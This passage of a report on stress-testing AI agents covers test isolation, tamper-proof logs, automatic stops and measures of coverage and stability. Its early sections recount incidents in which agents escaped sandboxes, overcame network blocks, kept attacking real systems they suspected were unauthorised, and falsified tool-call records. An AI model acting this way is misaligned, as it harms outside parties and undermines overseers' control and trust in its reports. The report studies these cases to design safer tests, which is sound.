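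Separate copies also keep the runs independent. In AISI's evaluation, one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so the ten runs can't be counted as ten separate discoveries. The margin of error calculated earlier for 30 warehouse runs would be wrong if agents in one run could help those in another.

Suppliers, carriers and the bank should be simulated services, with passwords that work nowhere else. Invented company names also need checking, given what happened with Opus 4.7. Internet standards reserve addresses ending in ".example" for this kind of use. Before each campaign, a program can try to reach an outside address from inside the test and cancel the campaign if it succeeds. Anthropic lists a check of all internet routes among the measures that could have prevented its incidents.

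The agent's instructions should also state which systems it may access. AISI's agents had not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet", according to its technical report, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. Anthropic thinks clear limits would probably have kept its models off the internet. But an instruction is weaker than a network block, because an agent can ignore the instruction or lose it when the harness compacts the agent's history.

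Isolation can lead an agent to look for a way out. In May, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on online files, which the sandbox blocked. This unintentionally made the task impossible, and the agent tried to get internet access. In the July evaluation, the 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of those discussed on the message board. The generator's solvability check should therefore cover any files and services that the sandbox blocks. Deliberately impossible scenarios need the strictest isolation. OpenAI is now extending its use of graders that reward agents in training for stopping safely on such tasks.

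### Limits, logs and stop conditions

The company should also set limits on real spending and computing time with its bank and cloud provider, where the agent can't change them. Limiting the agent's work may also help, because OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the more they reasoned. A daily cap on tool calls would limit the work without shortening the 200-day run.

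Complete logs are useful only if the agent can't alter them. Wijk and colleagues estimate that in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, agents had falsified parts of the record by making one tool call look like another. The cases they found were small experiments by the agents, but the researchers couldn't rule out tampering that left no trace. The company could compare the transcript with a separate record of network traffic stored outside the test. Someone or something also has to read the logs. Anthropic had transcripts of its earliest incidents for about three months before it found the incidents.

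When a severe alert pages staff, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. At ten seconds per tool call, a warehouse agent makes 180 calls in that time, and 100 parallel runs make 18,000. An automatic stop is safer. The test program could pause a run when the agent tries to contact an outside address, and pause the whole campaign if any attempt succeeds or two runs exchange messages. OpenAI is working on software that ends an evaluation if nobody answers the page.

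False alarms will interrupt some good runs, so the program should save each run's state so that staff can resume it. It should also keep stopped runs in the results, because discarding every run in which the agent tried to leave the test would make the agent look safer than it is.

An unattended test still needs someone on call who has the authority to stop it. OpenAI's staff saw the problem on 27 June but let the evaluation continue, and the leaders who handled the next alert didn't understand why the message board mattered. OpenAI is now writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It also reports that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is weak evidence about how they would perform in future incidents, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from this one.

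### What isolation costs

Isolating a test from real systems makes it safer but less realistic. A simulated carrier fails only in the ways somebody programmed, so the test can miss problems that arise when a real carrier changes its website or sends a bill in an unexpected format. An agent may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

A realistic simulation can be dangerous if the isolation fails, because the agent may mistake real systems for part of the test. Cybersecurity tests often include convincing details, so the agent can't conclude from a real-looking target that it has left the test. Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet and noted that publishing the package would then be wrong, but it reasoned its way back to the belief that everything was simulated.

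Some test setups fall between sealed and open. The company can record real services' responses and replay them, which works for price lists but not for bookings, where the response depends on the request. It can also let the agent use a carrier's test account through a gateway that passes only approved requests. AISI is adding detailed network controls of this general kind to keep its tests realistic. The company could run its harshest scenarios in full isolation and use the gateway only for milder ones.

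Leaving safeguards on can make a test both safer and more realistic. AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI removed safeguards to learn what a model could do without them. The warehouse company wants to know how its own agent will behave, so it should leave on every safeguard the agent will have in real use. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production harness and instructions could reduce agents' tendency to attack outside systems by a factor of more than 100.

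### Faulty models or careless set-up

Anthropic attributes its incidents mainly to the set-up, calling them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Its models had false information about where they were, and their task was to break into something. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also pointed to oversight in OpenAI's case, stressing that the company had missed warnings and failed to act on them.

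Other researchers place more of the blame on the models. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), they warn that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI partly agrees, listing cheating, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication and the adoption of other agents' goals as causes, alongside its missing safeguards. AISI also blames both its own prompts and the agent. Some prompts wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution, but in other runs the agent misbehaved despite having the instructions it needed.

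The set-up explains more of Anthropic's incidents than of OpenAI's. Anthropic had left a connection open, whereas OpenAI's agents overcame a block, and some continued after writing that the attack was probably unauthorised. The set-up doesn't fully explain Anthropic's incidents, though. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real, but this didn't make it stop, while the newer research model stopped when it recognised the same thing. Anthropic warns against reading much into this difference, because the models faced different tasks.

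Pan and colleagues treat such an incident as several failures at once rather than choosing a single cause. The agent finds a way out, doesn't stop, acts without permission on real systems and exposes weak oversight. This approach is more useful to a test designer, because a network block protects outsiders whichever explanation is right.

### Why these cases give no rate for ordinary use

The incidents can't show how often agents would do this in ordinary use. Anthropic found six cases in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, while AISI found ten in 122, or about one in 12. The rates differ largely because the conditions were so different. Anthropic doesn't report how many of its runs had an open connection, so its rate among those runs is unknown.

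AISI's 8% also combines results from models that behaved very differently. Mythos 5 accounts for nine of the ten runs, in 43 attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol for one, in 35. The other five models had none in 44 attempts. All the agents had been asked to break into computers, with classifiers turned off. Few companies would give a warehouse agent that task, and AISI states that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

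METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Even a larger count wouldn't show how often such cases occur without the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. Pan and colleagues therefore use incident reports to classify causes, not to calculate rates.

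## What coverage measures count

A campaign that finds few failures may simply have tested very little. To guard against this, test reports usually include a measure of coverage, which is a fraction:

coverage = items that the tests exercised / items on a declared list

A coverage figure means little unless the reader knows what it is a percentage of. The same warehouse runs could cover 75% of the agent's tools, 40% of the branches in its harness and almost none of the possible orders of events.

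### Code branches

A branch is one possible outcome of a decision in a program. The harness rule "if a payment exceeds $10,000, ask the manager" has two branches, and a campaign with only payments of $10,000 or less covers one of them. Programs can count branches automatically because the code contains all of them.

For an AI agent, that list includes only the harness, because the model's choices come from arithmetic on billions of numbers, which has no branches of this kind. Researchers have proposed counting the units or paths that tests activate inside a neural network, but *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) calls such measures imperfect and hard to interpret.

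In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the harness code in ten popular open-source agents the developers' own tests run. On average, the tests ran 49% of the lines and 37% of the branches. Some of this code is model-dependent, meaning that it uses the model's output or runs only because of it, such as the code that reads a tool call written by the model and looks up the tool. The tests ran 44% of the lines and 41% of the branches in model-dependent code. Line coverage of that code ranged from 5% for RD-Agent to 93% for Kimi Code, whose developers had built reusable fake model responses and local servers that let tests run code deep in the harness.

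They also examined 700 decisions in model-dependent code. The tests tried every outcome of 26% of the decisions, some outcomes of 25% and none of the other 50%. The table gives the share of decisions with every outcome tested, first sorted by the purpose of the decision and then by the kind of value it examines:

| Sorted by | Group | Fully covered |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Handling tool actions | 38.18% |
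| Purpose | Recovering from errors | 17.65% |
| Purpose | Coordinating the agent's work | 14.29% |
| Value examined | Contents of a tool call | 43.42% |
| Value examined | Generated content | 17.71% |

Every decision appears in both classifications, so generated content should be compared with the contents of tool calls (43.42%), not with the handling of tool actions (38.18%). Xiong and colleagues suggest that tool calls are easier to test because they follow a fixed format. A tester can list the possible arguments of a payment tool, but not everything a model might write to a customer. The low figure for error recovery matters most for stress testing because failed tools and scarce resources trigger that code.

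### Combinations of conditions

If the company varies ten conditions in its warehouse test, such as starting cash, tool failures and demand, with three levels each, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. At 22 hours per run, testing them all would take one machine about 148 years.

Pairwise testing uses a much shorter list. It requires every level of each condition to occur at least once with every level of every other condition. Ten conditions form 45 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of levels, so the list has 45 × 9 = 405 items. One run covers 45 of them, so a suite needs at least nine runs.

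A simple design covers every pair of levels in 27 runs. Each run has a different three-digit code abc, where each digit is 0, 1 or 2. The first three conditions take levels a, b and c, and the other seven take the remainders when a + b, a + 2b, a + c, a + 2c, b + c, b + 2c and a + b + c are divided by 3. Any two conditions then go through all nine combinations of levels, three times each. The 27 runs take 25 days on one machine. Search programs can often find smaller suites, but careful design doesn't gain much at this size, because 27 runs with random levels would cover about 96% of the pairs on average.

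Pairwise suites can miss failures that need three conditions at once. Suppose the first condition is cash shortage, the second is tool failures and the fourth, set to a + b, is demand, with level 2 the harshest for each. When cash shortage and tool failures are both at level 2, demand is always at level 1, because 2 + 2 = 4, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. The suite covers 100% of the pairs but never combines the worst cash shortage, the worst tool failures and the highest demand. Across all ten conditions, it covers 2,844 of the 3,240 combinations of three levels, or 88%. Some bugs need more than three conditions at once, including many that Hutchison and colleagues found in robots.

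The list also leaves out timing. If one condition is a wrong delivery time in the agent's notes and another is a supplier closure, any run that includes both, in either order, covers the pair. But the error may do serious harm only if it comes before the closure.

### Operating conditions of vehicles

Developers of self-driving cars define an operational design domain, the conditions in which they intend a car to drive itself. To measure coverage, testers divide this domain into cells. For example, five types of road, four kinds of weather and three levels of light give 60 cells, and a campaign that visits 45 of them has 75% coverage.

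The percentage depends heavily on how finely testers divide the domain. If they add four levels of traffic density, the number of cells rises to 240. If the car met only one traffic density in each of the original 45 cells, coverage falls to 19%, although the tests are the same. Testers have even more choice in how they divide continuous quantities such as speed. Koren and Kochenderfer's 32 combinations of starting conditions would have been 1,024 if they had split each range into quarters instead of halves.

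Cells also differ in importance. The 15 untested cells might account for 1% of real driving or for 30%. Testers can weight each cell by its share in the operational profile, but then rare conditions such as ice at night barely affect the total. They can avoid this problem by reporting both the weighted and unweighted figures. A single test in a cell is also weak evidence about it. If the car crashes in one of every 100 drives under certain conditions, one test drive there will miss the problem 99% of the time.

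### Tools, paths and states of agents

*Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) proposes a similar list for systems in which several AI agents work together. It represents the system as a network of agents and tools, then counts the agents that a task can reach, the tools each agent may use, the tools it may not use, and the links through which agents delegate work. Including forbidden tools is useful because ordinary tasks may never give an agent a reason to try one.

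*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for retesting agents after a change, defines five coverage measures. Three of them count items that a developer can list. Tool coverage is the share of available tools that the agent called at least once. Boundary coverage is the share of extreme tool inputs, such as an order for zero pallets, that the tests tried. Model coverage is the share of the intended language models that the tests included.

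Nobody can list every path, meaning every sequence of actions and tool calls an agent might take. Bhardwaj therefore estimates the number of paths with Chao1, a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in an area:

estimated total = d + f₁² / (2f₂)

Here d is the number of different paths seen, f₁ is the number seen exactly once and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. Suppose 100 short tests show 40 paths, 20 of them once and 10 twice. The estimated total is 40 + 400/20 = 60, so path coverage is 67%. If the next test shows a new path, d rises to 41 and f₁ to 21. The estimated total then rises to about 63, and coverage falls to 65%. Bhardwaj acknowledges that coverage can temporarily fall in this way.

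The problem is much worse for long runs. Two warehouse runs of 8,000 tool calls will almost never follow the same path, so f₂ is zero and the formula would divide by zero. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) gives a substitute, d + f₁(f₁ − 1)/2. If 30 runs all follow different paths, the estimated total is 465 paths and coverage is 6.5%. With 60 such runs, the total is 1,830 and coverage is 3.3%, so doubling the tests roughly halves the measured coverage. Path coverage makes sense for this agent only if the company groups similar paths, for instance by recording only the order in which the agent first used each tool.

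For states, Bhardwaj replaces the denominator with a constant. A state combines the agent's position in its workflow, its stored values and its recent conversation, and the tester decides which states are similar enough to count as one. If the tests reach n different states, state coverage is

C = 1 − exp(−n/λ)

where λ is the number of states the tester expects for that type of agent. With 230 states, C is 0.90 if λ is 100 and 0.68 if λ is 200. A tester could therefore raise the score from 0.68 to 0.90 without running another test. The scale is also unusual. A campaign that reaches exactly the expected number of states scores 0.63, and no finite number of states gives a score of 1. The score can show whether coverage rose between two campaigns with the same λ and the same grouping of states, but it isn't the share of an agent's states that the tests have reached.

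### Skill coverage

Many agents also work from skills, which are reusable written instructions for a type of task. In *Skill Coverage*, Tan, Huang and Sun (2026) turned these instructions into lists of constraints, each with a condition and a required behaviour. For example, when adding calculated values to a spreadsheet, the agent shall use Excel formulas. A run covers a constraint if the condition arises, and then passes or fails it depending on whether the agent behaves as required.

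A constraint counts as covered even when the agent violates it. Suppose the warehouse agent is instructed to phone a supplier before paying into a new bank account. If it pays a fraudster without phoning, the run still covers that instruction. The run doesn't cover it if no one asks the agent to pay into a new account.

Tan and colleagues used a language model to extract constraints from 202 skills, and people corrected the resulting list, which had 4,283 constraints in its final form. They then examined runs of five agent-model combinations on the 87 tasks of SkillsBench, a benchmark for agents that use skills. On average, the runs covered only 39% to 46% of the constraints.

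The agents that completed the most tasks did not cover the most constraints. Codex with GPT-5.5 completed 53% of the tasks and covered 44% of the constraints, while OpenHands with DeepSeek V4 Pro completed 40% and covered 46%. Within each combination of agent and model, however, successful runs covered more constraints than unsuccessful ones, by about 10 percentage points on average. The small differences between combinations may not be real, because coverage was judged by a model whose judgments differed from people's on 11% of a sample.

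The list of failed constraints can help developers improve an agent. Tan and colleagues rewrote the skills to emphasise instructions that agents had broken, then repeated the failed tasks. On average, 16% of the new attempts succeeded. Some would probably have succeeded without the rewriting, so it explains only part of the improvement.

### Auditing safety benchmarks

A benchmark can also leave out whole kinds of unsafe behaviour. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measures this by checking whether rules that prevent a benchmark's known failures also prevent new ones.

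They first had a language model write a safety rule for each benchmark case, specific enough to stop the agent from failing it. A program and human reviewers reduced these to a small set that still prevented all the benchmark's failures. Separately, a model listed sequences of tool calls that could go wrong and turned them into 500 new test cases, most of them without a malicious user. Chen and colleagues then added the rules to the agent's instructions one at a time, retested the cases that were still unsafe and removed those that became safe. The uncovered rate is

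uncovered rate = cases still unsafe after the last rule / cases generated

They audited three benchmarks in four settings each, such as email or travel, with three older models as the agent. The table shows the lowest and highest rates across the four settings:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 52–70% | 52–63% | 11–28% |
| AgentHarm | 13–19% | 6–10% | 12–20% |
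| ToolSafety | 42–78% | 6–30% | 10–35% |

Chen and colleagues summarise their results as uncovering "more than 20%" of unsafe behaviours, but 17 of the 36 individual rates are below 20%, including all 12 for AgentHarm. With GPT-5 as the agent, the rates in five Agent-SafetyBench settings are between 7% and 13%.

The uncovered rate is a fraction of the cases that one generator wrote, so it does not measure how much of all unsafe behaviour a benchmark misses. When a simpler generator wrote the cases for the email setting of Agent-SafetyBench, the rate for GPT-4o-mini fell from 56% to 32%. The rate also depends on how well the agent applies rules to new situations. In ToolSafety's web-search setting, it was 42% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

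Errors in judging can raise or lower the rate. The judge was about 91.5% accurate, and its false alarms can leave safe cases in the count. The method can also undercount, because it retests an unsafe case after every rule and removes it the first time the agent behaves safely, which may happen by chance. The study is good evidence that these benchmarks miss many failures, but its exact percentages mean little outside its set-up.

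### Estimating how much remains undiscovered

Another approach needs no complete list. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats testing like a survey of insects in a rainforest. Each test is a captured insect, and the behaviour it shows is the insect's species. Ecologists can estimate how many species they haven't seen from the number they have seen only once or twice, and testers can do the same with behaviours.

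The main quantity is the discovery probability, the chance that the next test shows a behaviour not yet seen. The Good-Turing estimate of it is

U = f₁ / n

where n is the number of tests and f₁ is the number of behaviours seen exactly once. If 12 of the behaviours seen in 10,000 tests occurred exactly once, U is 12/10,000, or 0.12%. The company should then expect to run about 833 more tests before seeing something new.

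This works because any one of the 10,000 tests can be treated as if it came after the others. Its behaviour would be new only if none of the other 9,999 had shown it. That is true for 12 of the tests, so 12 in 10,000 is a natural estimate of how often a further test will show something new.

If no test has failed, U is also an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next generated test fails, because a first failure would be a new behaviour. That chance can be very different from the failure rate in real use.

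Böhme tried the method on the fuzzer AFL while it tested a program that reads images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths through the program had occurred exactly once, so U was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, U was 0.8 in a million. AFL found no crashes in a week of testing.

His estimates of the total number of paths, made with the Chao1 formula, were less accurate. After 12 hours, AFL had found 4,944 paths, an estimated 78% of the total. The estimate made after a full week put those same paths at about 91%. After 24 hours, the estimate was that roughly 110 paths remained, but AFL found around 300 more over the next six days.

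Good-Turing estimates assume that each test is an independent draw from the same distribution. A test breaks this assumption if it changes the starting state of later tests, as happened in AISI's evaluation. Böhme recommends restoring the same starting state before every test.

A generator that learns from earlier tests also breaks the assumption. AFL modifies inputs that reached new code, so one discovery can lead to many more. After ten minutes, it had run 70.5% of the image program's statements. Böhme's method forecast that this share would be 71.7% after 15 minutes, but it reached 83.3%. Forecasts made later in the campaign were much closer. Attackers that reuse successful strategies, like those of Kurakin and colleagues, could cause similar errors. One solution is to stop the generator from learning, run a separate batch of tests and calculate U from that batch alone.

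The estimate also depends on what counts as a different behaviour and on the number of tests. If the company treats every sequence of 8,000 tool calls as a separate behaviour, every run is new and U is 100%. If it records only whether the run passed or failed, U will probably reach zero within a few runs. A useful classification is between these extremes, such as grouping runs by which rules the agent broke and which shortages it met. With 270 warehouse runs instead of 10,000 short tests, 12 behaviours seen once would give a discovery probability of 4.4%.

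The discovery probability U, even when very low, covers only behaviours that the generator can produce. If the generator never takes two carriers offline at once, U can fall to zero while the agent's response to a double outage remains unknown. When a language model writes the scenarios, the estimate therefore leaves out any situation that the model fails to generate.

### Whether coverage predicts fault finding

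The best-known study of whether tests with higher coverage find more faults is by Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014). *Silent Success* (2026) reports that they measured 31,000 test suites for five Java programs and found only a low to moderate correlation between coverage and fault detection among suites of similar size. Controlling for size matters because a larger suite tends to cover more code and find more faults, even if coverage itself makes no difference. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that "high levels of coverage do not indicate that a test suite is effective", as quoted in *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (2016).

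Later results are mixed. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) reviews a study by Kochhar and colleagues in which coverage correlated moderately with finding real bugs in one system and strongly in another. It also cites Chekam and colleagues, who found that fault detection rises significantly only once coverage is high. If that holds generally, going from 30% to 50% coverage may bring little benefit, while the last few percentage points matter a lot. Some of the reported correlations may also be too high. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) cites evidence that the correlation is stronger in artificially assembled test suites than in those written by developers.

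*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026) reports weak to moderate correlations, all below 0.5, between the coverage of test suites written by language models and the real bugs they found. The correlations between per-model averages were moderate to strong. Coverage may therefore be a reasonable way to compare models as test writers, but it is a poor guide to how well any single suite finds bugs.

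The most direct evidence for agents comes from Xiong and colleagues, who measured mutation scores, the share of deliberately inserted faults that make at least one test fail. Across the ten agents, their figures give a correlation of about 0.97 between line coverage and mutation score in model-dependent code. Some correlation is unavoidable, since a test can't detect a fault in code it never runs. The comparison also doesn't control for the number of tests.

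Agents with nearly equal coverage show how much else matters:

| Agent | Lines covered | Inserted faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| Aider | 54% | 35% |
| OpenHands | 55% | 42% |
| OpenClaw | 57% | 53% |

On average, the tests caught 34% of the inserted faults, never ran 38%, and ran another 26% without detecting them. So they missed roughly four in ten of the faults they ran. Better checks would help catch those, but more coverage would not. *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries* (2021) similarly cites advice to improve oracles along with coverage.

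Xiong and colleagues also built HarnessTester, a program that writes tests for uncovered model-dependent code. It raised coverage more than existing test generators did, and its tests detected 43 of 250 known bugs from the agents' histories, compared with two for the best existing generator. It then found 122 bugs in current versions, 69 of which developers have confirmed. This suggests that covering neglected code exposes real faults. But HarnessTester also creates more realistic set-ups than the other generators, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of coverage, and its tests still missed 83% of the known bugs.

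Coverage of tools, paths and states deserves less confidence. Bhardwaj argues that higher coverage of these should also go with more faults found, by analogy with a "well-established correlation" in ordinary software. That argument is weak because the results for ordinary software are mixed.

### What low and high coverage show

Low coverage shows where evidence is missing. If no supplier changed its bank account during the campaign, the campaign provides no evidence of how the company's agent handles such a change, even if few runs failed. The agent may still handle the change well. The company should add a scenario in which a supplier changes its account and use the oracle to check the result.

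High coverage means that the campaign exercised most of the listed items at least once. The agent may still fail on those items with other values, in other combinations or on another attempt, and the oracle may have missed some failures.

The list may also be incomplete. *Silent Success* describes nine cases in which people drew a stronger conclusion from software checks than the checks supported. In seven of them, a single query, command or comparison would have revealed the problem. The warehouse company can similarly compare its list of tools with those the live agent can call. If the list has 12 tools and the live agent has 14, a campaign with a reported coverage of 100% has tested only 86% of the agent's tools. The report should also name the items that no run exercised, since two campaigns with 90% coverage can miss very different items.

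## What stability measures count

Coverage measures show which conditions a campaign tried, while stability measures show how little the system's behaviour changed. People use "stability" for three different properties, and recovery after a fault is a fourth that testers should report with them:

| Property | Question | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Does the agent get the same result when nothing changes? | All 30 runs from one starting state end with every order shipped |
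| Robustness | How much worse does it do under disturbance? | Success falls from 90% to 85% when a tenth of tool calls fail |
| Stability over time | Does its behaviour change as the weeks pass? | It handles a late delivery as well on day 180 as on day 5 |
| Recovery | How quickly does it return to normal after a fault? | It clears the backlog two days after an outage |

An agent can have one of these properties without the others. For example, it may ship every order in every run when its tools work but fail whenever a carrier's booking service goes down.

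In control theory, a system is stable if it stays near its resting state, or returns to it, after a small push. Engineers can prove stability from equations that describe the system's motion. Nobody has such equations for an AI agent, so testers have to estimate its stability from test runs.

### Repeating the same run

A language model usually picks each word at random from the likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely word. Its outputs can still vary at that setting, partly because of tiny rounding differences in the computers that run it.

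In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent two small, older models the same prompts 20 or 30 times each. At temperature zero, GPT-4o mini gave the equivalent of about seven different answers in 30 attempts. Nicholson compared only the wording, so a harmless paraphrase counts as a different answer. The paper calls this variation between repeats of the same prompt "drift", a word most researchers use for change over time.

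Whether an agent succeeds consistently matters more than whether its wording varies. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested six agents on 500 programming tasks, running the whole set ten times at each of two temperatures, for 60,000 runs. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical rounds, and setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation. A company that tests its agent once before an update and once after it could therefore mistake a three-point difference due to chance for an improvement.

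### A consistency score that ignores success

Researchers at Princeton University have proposed a set of formulas for these properties. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define outcome consistency as

C_out = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs of a task that succeed. A task scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed. A success rate of 0.9 gives (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64, and a success rate of 0.1 gives (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. An agent that fails nine times in ten therefore counts as exactly as consistent as one that succeeds nine times in ten.

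Rabanser and colleagues deliberately score consistency separately from ability. Two agents that both succeed in 60% of runs can therefore get very different scores. An agent that always completes the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1, while an agent with a 60% chance on every task scores 0.04. The consistent agent is easier to use, because a company can give it the tasks it completes and handle the rest itself.

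A stability score reported without the success rate can make a useless agent look dependable. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on data analysis, measures the gap between the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts and the share solved every time. GLM-5.3-Flash had a gap of about 23 points on one group of 48 tasks. On another group of 18, its gap was zero, the best possible value, because it solved none of them.

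Running each task only a few times also inflates the consistency score. With K runs per task, the score is too high by 4p(1 − p)/K on average, where p is the probability of success. An agent that succeeds half the time should score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average.

Rabanser and colleagues measure the steadiness of costs in a similar way:

C_res = exp(−average of σ/μ)

Here μ is a resource's mean use across runs, σ is its standard deviation, and the average covers all measured resources. If the warehouse agent's tool calls vary by 10% of their mean and its spending by 50%, the average is 0.3 and the score is 0.74. The score measures only how predictable the spending is, not whether it is reasonable.

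### Loss under disturbance

The fault-robustness ratio compares the success rate with injected faults to the rate without them:

R_fault = min(success rate with faults / success rate without faults, 1)

An agent that falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9, and so does one that falls from 20% to 18%. The score is capped at 1 so that an agent gets no extra credit for doing better with faults, which can happen by chance. Rabanser and colleagues use the same ratio for reworded instructions and for changes in data format, such as a different way of writing dates.

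The ratio can also hide changes in individual tasks. Suppose the agent completes 80 of 100 tasks when there are no faults and 72 when there are. With faults, it may have failed eight of the original 80, or it may have failed 20 of them and completed 12 others. Comparing the two results for each task would distinguish these cases, although some of the changes will be random.

### Recovery after a fault

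A ratio of success rates doesn't show how long the damage from a fault lasts. Suppose a carrier's booking service is down on days 50 and 51 of a 200-day test, and two agents each ship 97% of their orders over the full test. One clears its backlog by day 53. The other writes in its notes that the carrier is unreliable and uses a more expensive one until day 90.

Pan and colleagues therefore treat recoverability as a separate dimension, with measures such as the time to detect a fault, the time to repair it and the share of successful rollbacks. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) also has testers report how often an agent recovers and how long it takes to reach a safe state. The warehouse company could record when the agent detected the outage, when it stopped promising deliveries it couldn't make, and when the backlog returned to its earlier size. It should also check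 whether the agent cancelled any duplicate bookings, since an empty backlog doesn't prove that the agent repaired all the damage.

### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues applied their measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them.

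Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The researchers then reworded the instructions in five ways, changed data formats and injected tool faults. They also asked each agent how confident it was in its result and had a language model check whether the agent had broken any rules.

The overall reliability score improved only slightly over the two years, even though the models solved more tasks. The score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose similar types of action in each run but in a different order. Rewording the instructions hurt some models much more than others.

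Part of the slow improvement may come from the consistency formula. If a new model succeeds in half its attempts at a task that the old model always failed, consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0, even though the new model is better at it. The study also covers only two benchmarks, with one agent harness for each.

Most agents scored close to 1 on fault robustness, but the test was probably milder than it sounds. The software selected 20% of tool calls for a fault. According to the published pseudocode, it then retried each of these calls up to three times, with chances of recovery of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent receives an error only if all three retries fail:

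0.20 × 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.021

If the real software works the same way, only about 2% of calls returned an error to the agent, so the high scores are weak evidence of how the agent would perform in a warehouse where 10% or 20% of calls fail.

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Predictability measures how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the score because an average could hide rare but catastrophic failures, such as those of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does enormous damage in the other 1%.

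They report safety separately, as

R_saf = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of violations

with severity set at 0.25, 0.5 or 1. This score is also an average, so it has some of the same problem. An agent that commits the most severe kind of violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits minor violations in 4%. The company should therefore report the number of violations at each level of severity and set a separate limit for the worst.

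### Success on every attempt

Another measure of repeatability is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts, usually written pass^k. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance of success p, pass^k equals p^k. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has about a 35% chance of ten successes in a row. Consistent failure doesn't raise the score, because an agent that succeeds 10% of the time has almost no chance of ten successes in a row.

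Testers can estimate the measure from n attempts, of which c succeeded, by calculating the share of all groups of k attempts that contain only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With eight successes in ten attempts, there are 45 possible pairs and 28 of them contain two successes, so the estimate for two in a row is 62%.

The estimate becomes very unstable when k is close to n. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives an example with eight successes in ten attempts, where the estimate for eight in a row is 1/45, or 2.2%. It interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But if the true success rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8⁸, or 16.8%. One more success in the same ten attempts would have raised the estimate from 2.2% to 20%, so ten attempts at one task are far too few to estimate this chance reliably.

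Raising an average success rate to the power k to estimate the chance of k successes in a row can also mislead. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that when repeated attempts share hidden conditions, such as the difficulty of a task, the correct figure is the average of p^k, where p is the success rate under each set of conditions. This is never lower than that estimate. Suppose an agent always succeeds in half the scenarios and has a 60% chance of success on each attempt in the other half. Its average success rate is 80%, which gives an estimated 16.8% chance of eight successes in a row. The actual chance for a randomly chosen scenario repeated eight times is 51%.

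In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, and repeated each task 20 times. A program checked the final database for missing, wrong and extra changes.

| Model | Average success | Success in all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
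| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

If Claude Opus 5 had the same 66.5% chance on every task, it would succeed 20 times in a row only about 0.03% of the time. The actual rate is 47.5%, so it completes many tasks very reliably and has most of its failures on the others. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once, so it could do most of them but seldom succeeded on every attempt. For an unattended agent, the rate of success in all 20 attempts is more useful, because nobody is there to notice a failure and try again.

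The estimate of pass^k, like the Good-Turing estimate, is valid only if testers reset the environment between attempts, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out.

### The Agent Stability Index

Some researchers have tried to combine stability measures into one number that a company can watch over time. The Agent Stability Index, which Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes for systems of several AI agents, combines 12 measures in four groups:

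| Group | Weight | What the three measures track |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Meaning of outputs, reasoning steps, accuracy of stated confidence |
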